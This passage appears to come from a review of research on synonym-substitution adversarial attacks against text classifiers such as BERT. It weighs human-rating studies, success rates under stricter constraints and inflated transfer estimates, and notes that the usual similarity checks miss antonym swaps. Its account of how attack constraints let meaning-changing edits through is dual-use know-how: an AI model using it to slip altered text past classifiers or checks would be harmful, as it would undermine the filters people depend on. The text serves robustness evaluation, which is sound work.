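Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked crowd workers to judge individual word swaps, 100 from each of four attacks. The workers saw each swap highlighted in an 11-word stretch of text and rated how far they agreed that it preserved the meaning, from 1 to 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree". The average rating was above 5 for 24% of TextFooler's swaps, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's.

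The study counts an altered text as valid only if every swap in it is valid. If v is the share of valid swaps and p(i) is the share of texts with i swaps, it estimates the share of valid texts as

Σᵢ p(i) · vⁱ.

With v = 0.24, a text has a 24% chance of being valid after one swap, 5.8% after two and 1.4% after three. From this, Hauser and colleagues conclude that 96% to 99% of the successful texts do not preserve the original meaning.

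The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are valid independently of one another. If valid swaps tend to occur in the same texts, the formula underestimates the share of valid texts. In the extreme case, where a text's swaps are either all valid or all invalid, 24% of the texts with two swaps would be valid instead of 5.8%. Hauser and colleagues, however, expect an overestimate, because several changes that are tolerable individually may spoil a sentence together.

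Even if the estimate is right, it does not mean that 96% of TextFooler's successes are false, because requiring every swap to preserve meaning is far stricter than requiring the text to keep its label. "A great meal" and "a huge meal" differ in meaning, but the rest of a review usually makes its sentiment clear. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people gave 85.9% of TextFooler's texts their original label.

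To find the source of the bad swaps, Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 swaps that PWWS made in AG News stories. They used a program to identify the sense in which each original word was used. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms of the original word in that sense, while 75.4% were synonyms of it in some other sense. Nearly all the rest were other forms of the same word.

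The figure of 75.4% may overstate the problem, because no human judged these swaps and programs that identify word senses make mistakes. WordNet also draws fine distinctions, so a synonym from a neighbouring sense may be acceptable. But the ratings collected by Hauser and colleagues suggest the same cause. PWWS's swaps averaged 3.83 when workers saw only the two words and 2.70 when they saw the context.

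Other sources of words contain even fewer synonyms. Among the 30 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors, Chiang and Lee found an average of 1.2 WordNet synonyms, only 0.2 of them in the right sense. BERT's 30 most likely words for a masked position contained an average of 0.4 synonyms, and included an antonym for only about one word in 17. But an attack searches for the most damaging candidate, so it may well pick an antonym when there is one.

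The usual checks do not catch replacement words that change a text's meaning. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the sentence-similarity score about as little as replacing them with synonyms. Replacing up to ten words with random common ones kept the score at roughly 0.80 or higher, and many attacks set the minimum score at 0.85 or lower.

### Success under stricter constraints

Morris and colleagues studied how often an attack still succeeds when its constraints match human judgement. People rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the altered texts preserved the original meaning, where 3 is "not sure" and 4 is "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those from the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70.

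The researchers then used human ratings to set new limits for TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity between the old and new words from 0.5 in the version they tested to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of 0.98, and added a grammar checker. The table compares the original and stricter attacks against BERT.

| Dataset | Success, original | Success, stricter | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, stricter |
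|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

The word-similarity limit causes most of the drop. The stricter attack would succeed on 52.9% of MR reviews without that limit, 28.7% without the sentence limit, and 11.6% without the grammar checker.

Hauser and colleagues found another reason for TextFooler's high success rate. The attack compares each new version of the text with the previous version instead of the original, so each step can pass the similarity check while the text drifts further away. When they made the attack compare every version with the original, without raising either similarity limit, success against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. With limits of 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences, it fell to 7.5% and 11.1%.

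Strict limits also reject good swaps, so these low rates do not measure how often a classifier fails on properly altered texts. Hauser and colleagues point out that people accepted some swaps with scores well below the limits that Morris and colleagues chose. A better search for harmless edits might find errors that the stricter TextFooler misses.

Not all the swaps that pass the limits read well. Chiang and Lee noticed that the stricter attack often just changes a word's ending, because different forms of one word have very similar vectors. The grammar checker is supposed to stop this, but when they put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each news story, it reported an average of 0.97 errors. However, a wrong ending rarely changes the true label. In an example from Morris and colleagues, BERT changed its label for "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" when "film" became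 "films". The new sentence is slightly odd, but the advice to skip the film is the same, so BERT made a real error.

The same study tested whether looser constraints explain TextFooler's reported lead over the genetic attack. With TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of MR reviews and TextFooler's own search on 91.1%. With the strict constraints, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%. The genetic search is therefore slightly better at finding combinations of swaps, though it needed more than 40 times as many queries.

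### Whether it matters if people notice

People often notice that something is wrong. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants suspected 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the unaltered ones. They picked out 45% of the changed words in the texts they suspected. They suspected 87% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated least clear, but only 26% of those they rated clearest.

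The survey also concludes that grammatical errors do not make people more suspicious, but this may come from misreading the answers. The question was whether the text respects the rules of grammar, so "yes" means that it has no errors. Participants suspected 44.6% of the texts in the "yes" group and 73.0% of those in the "no" group, which would mean that errors do raise suspicion. The same misreading would explain why CLARE seems to have the most errors when people see its texts alone and the fewest when they see them beside the originals.

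Some researchers doubt that attacks need to go unnoticed. Yangyi Chen and colleagues challenge the requirement in the title of their 2022 paper, *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations Be Imperceptible?* Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download an illegally shared document, who may know that someone has altered it but not care as long as the content is intact. But Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that awkward wording defeats the purpose of a fraudulent email because it makes the reader suspicious.

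Whether it matters that readers suspect an alteration depends on what the attacker wants. A change in the label readers would give the text always matters, even if they cannot tell that the text was altered. If an altered review is still clearly positive, a classifier that calls it negative is wrong, however obvious the alteration.

### False transfer

A text whose true label has changed will seem to transfer to every accurate classifier. Let v be the share of altered texts that keep their true label, t the transfer rate among those texts, and a the share of the others to which the target gives a new label. The measured transfer rate is

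v · t + (1 − v) · a.

Suppose 100 altered texts fool a substitute model, 70 of them keep their true label, and 14 of those 70 fool the target. The real transfer rate is 20%. If the target also gives a new label to 27 of the other 30, whose true label has changed, the measured rate across all 100 is 41%. A more accurate target would relabel even more of the 30 and so look more vulnerable.

One way to judge the size of the effect on human readers is to compare it with the effect on a classifier. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants' accuracy fell from 88.8% on unaltered texts to 63.5% on the particle swarm attack's texts. BERT's accuracy fell by almost the same amount, from 90.3% to 64.7%, in the transfer test by Zang and colleagues on short film-review sentences. TextFooler's texts lowered people's accuracy by 2.9 points, and the texts it generated by attacking an LSTM lowered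 BERT's accuracy on IMDB by 3.0 points.

The close match is partly luck, since the people and the classifiers saw different texts. On IMDB's long reviews, texts from the particle swarm attack lowered BERT's accuracy by only 15 points. But the comparison shows that changed or confusing texts could account for a transfer effect of this size, even if the target model classified every text as a person would. It also suggests that CLARE could appear to transfer better than TextFooler on reviews only because it changes more true labels.

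Attacking several substitute models at once may make the problem worse. Suppose that the true label has changed for 100 of 1,000 altered texts, and that each classifier changes its answer on 90% of these and on 30% of the other 900. Each classifier then changes its answer on 360 texts, and the true label has changed for 90 of them, or 25%. If the classifiers err independently within each group, three classifiers all change their answers on about 97 texts, and the true label has changed for 73 of those, or 75%. Real classifiers share weaknesses, so the rise would be smaller, but selecting texts that change every model's answer still favors texts whose true label has changed, for which the new answers are correct.

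To build the AdvGLUE benchmark, Wang and colleagues filtered altered texts for transfer between three models and for the extent of the changes, then had five trained crowd workers label each one. They discarded about 30% to 40% of the filtered texts because fewer than four workers agreed, and another 20% to 30% because the workers agreed on a label different from the original. At least half of the filtered texts were therefore ambiguous or had a new label. These figures cover five language tasks and include attacks that rewrite sentences, so the share for word swaps alone may differ.

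After filtering, TextFooler's success rate on film-review sentences fell from 95.4% to 9.0%, and BERT-Attack's fell from 39.8% to 4.0%. Wang and colleagues say around 90% of the texts from existing attacks either change the meaning or mislead people. That overstates what the human readers found, because the 90% includes texts the researchers had already discarded for failing to transfer or changing too many words.

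AdvGLUE provides good evidence that some attacks really do transfer to unseen models. The six ordinary classifiers that the attacks had not used scored between 33% and 67% on its sentiment texts. Their errors are mostly genuine, since people had confirmed the labels. A single worker agreed with the majority about 87% of the time on the filtered texts, but a high figure was almost certain because the filter required four of five workers to agree.

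To measure the ordinary transfer rate of valid texts, researchers could have people label all the texts that fooled a substitute, without first selecting those that transfer. They could then remove the texts whose label had changed and test the rest on an unseen classifier. This would be especially useful for SEP-Attack, which has no check on the meaning of the whole text. Its 99.1% success rate against BERT on IMDB reviews may come almost entirely from real errors, or partly from reviews whose meaning the attack changed.
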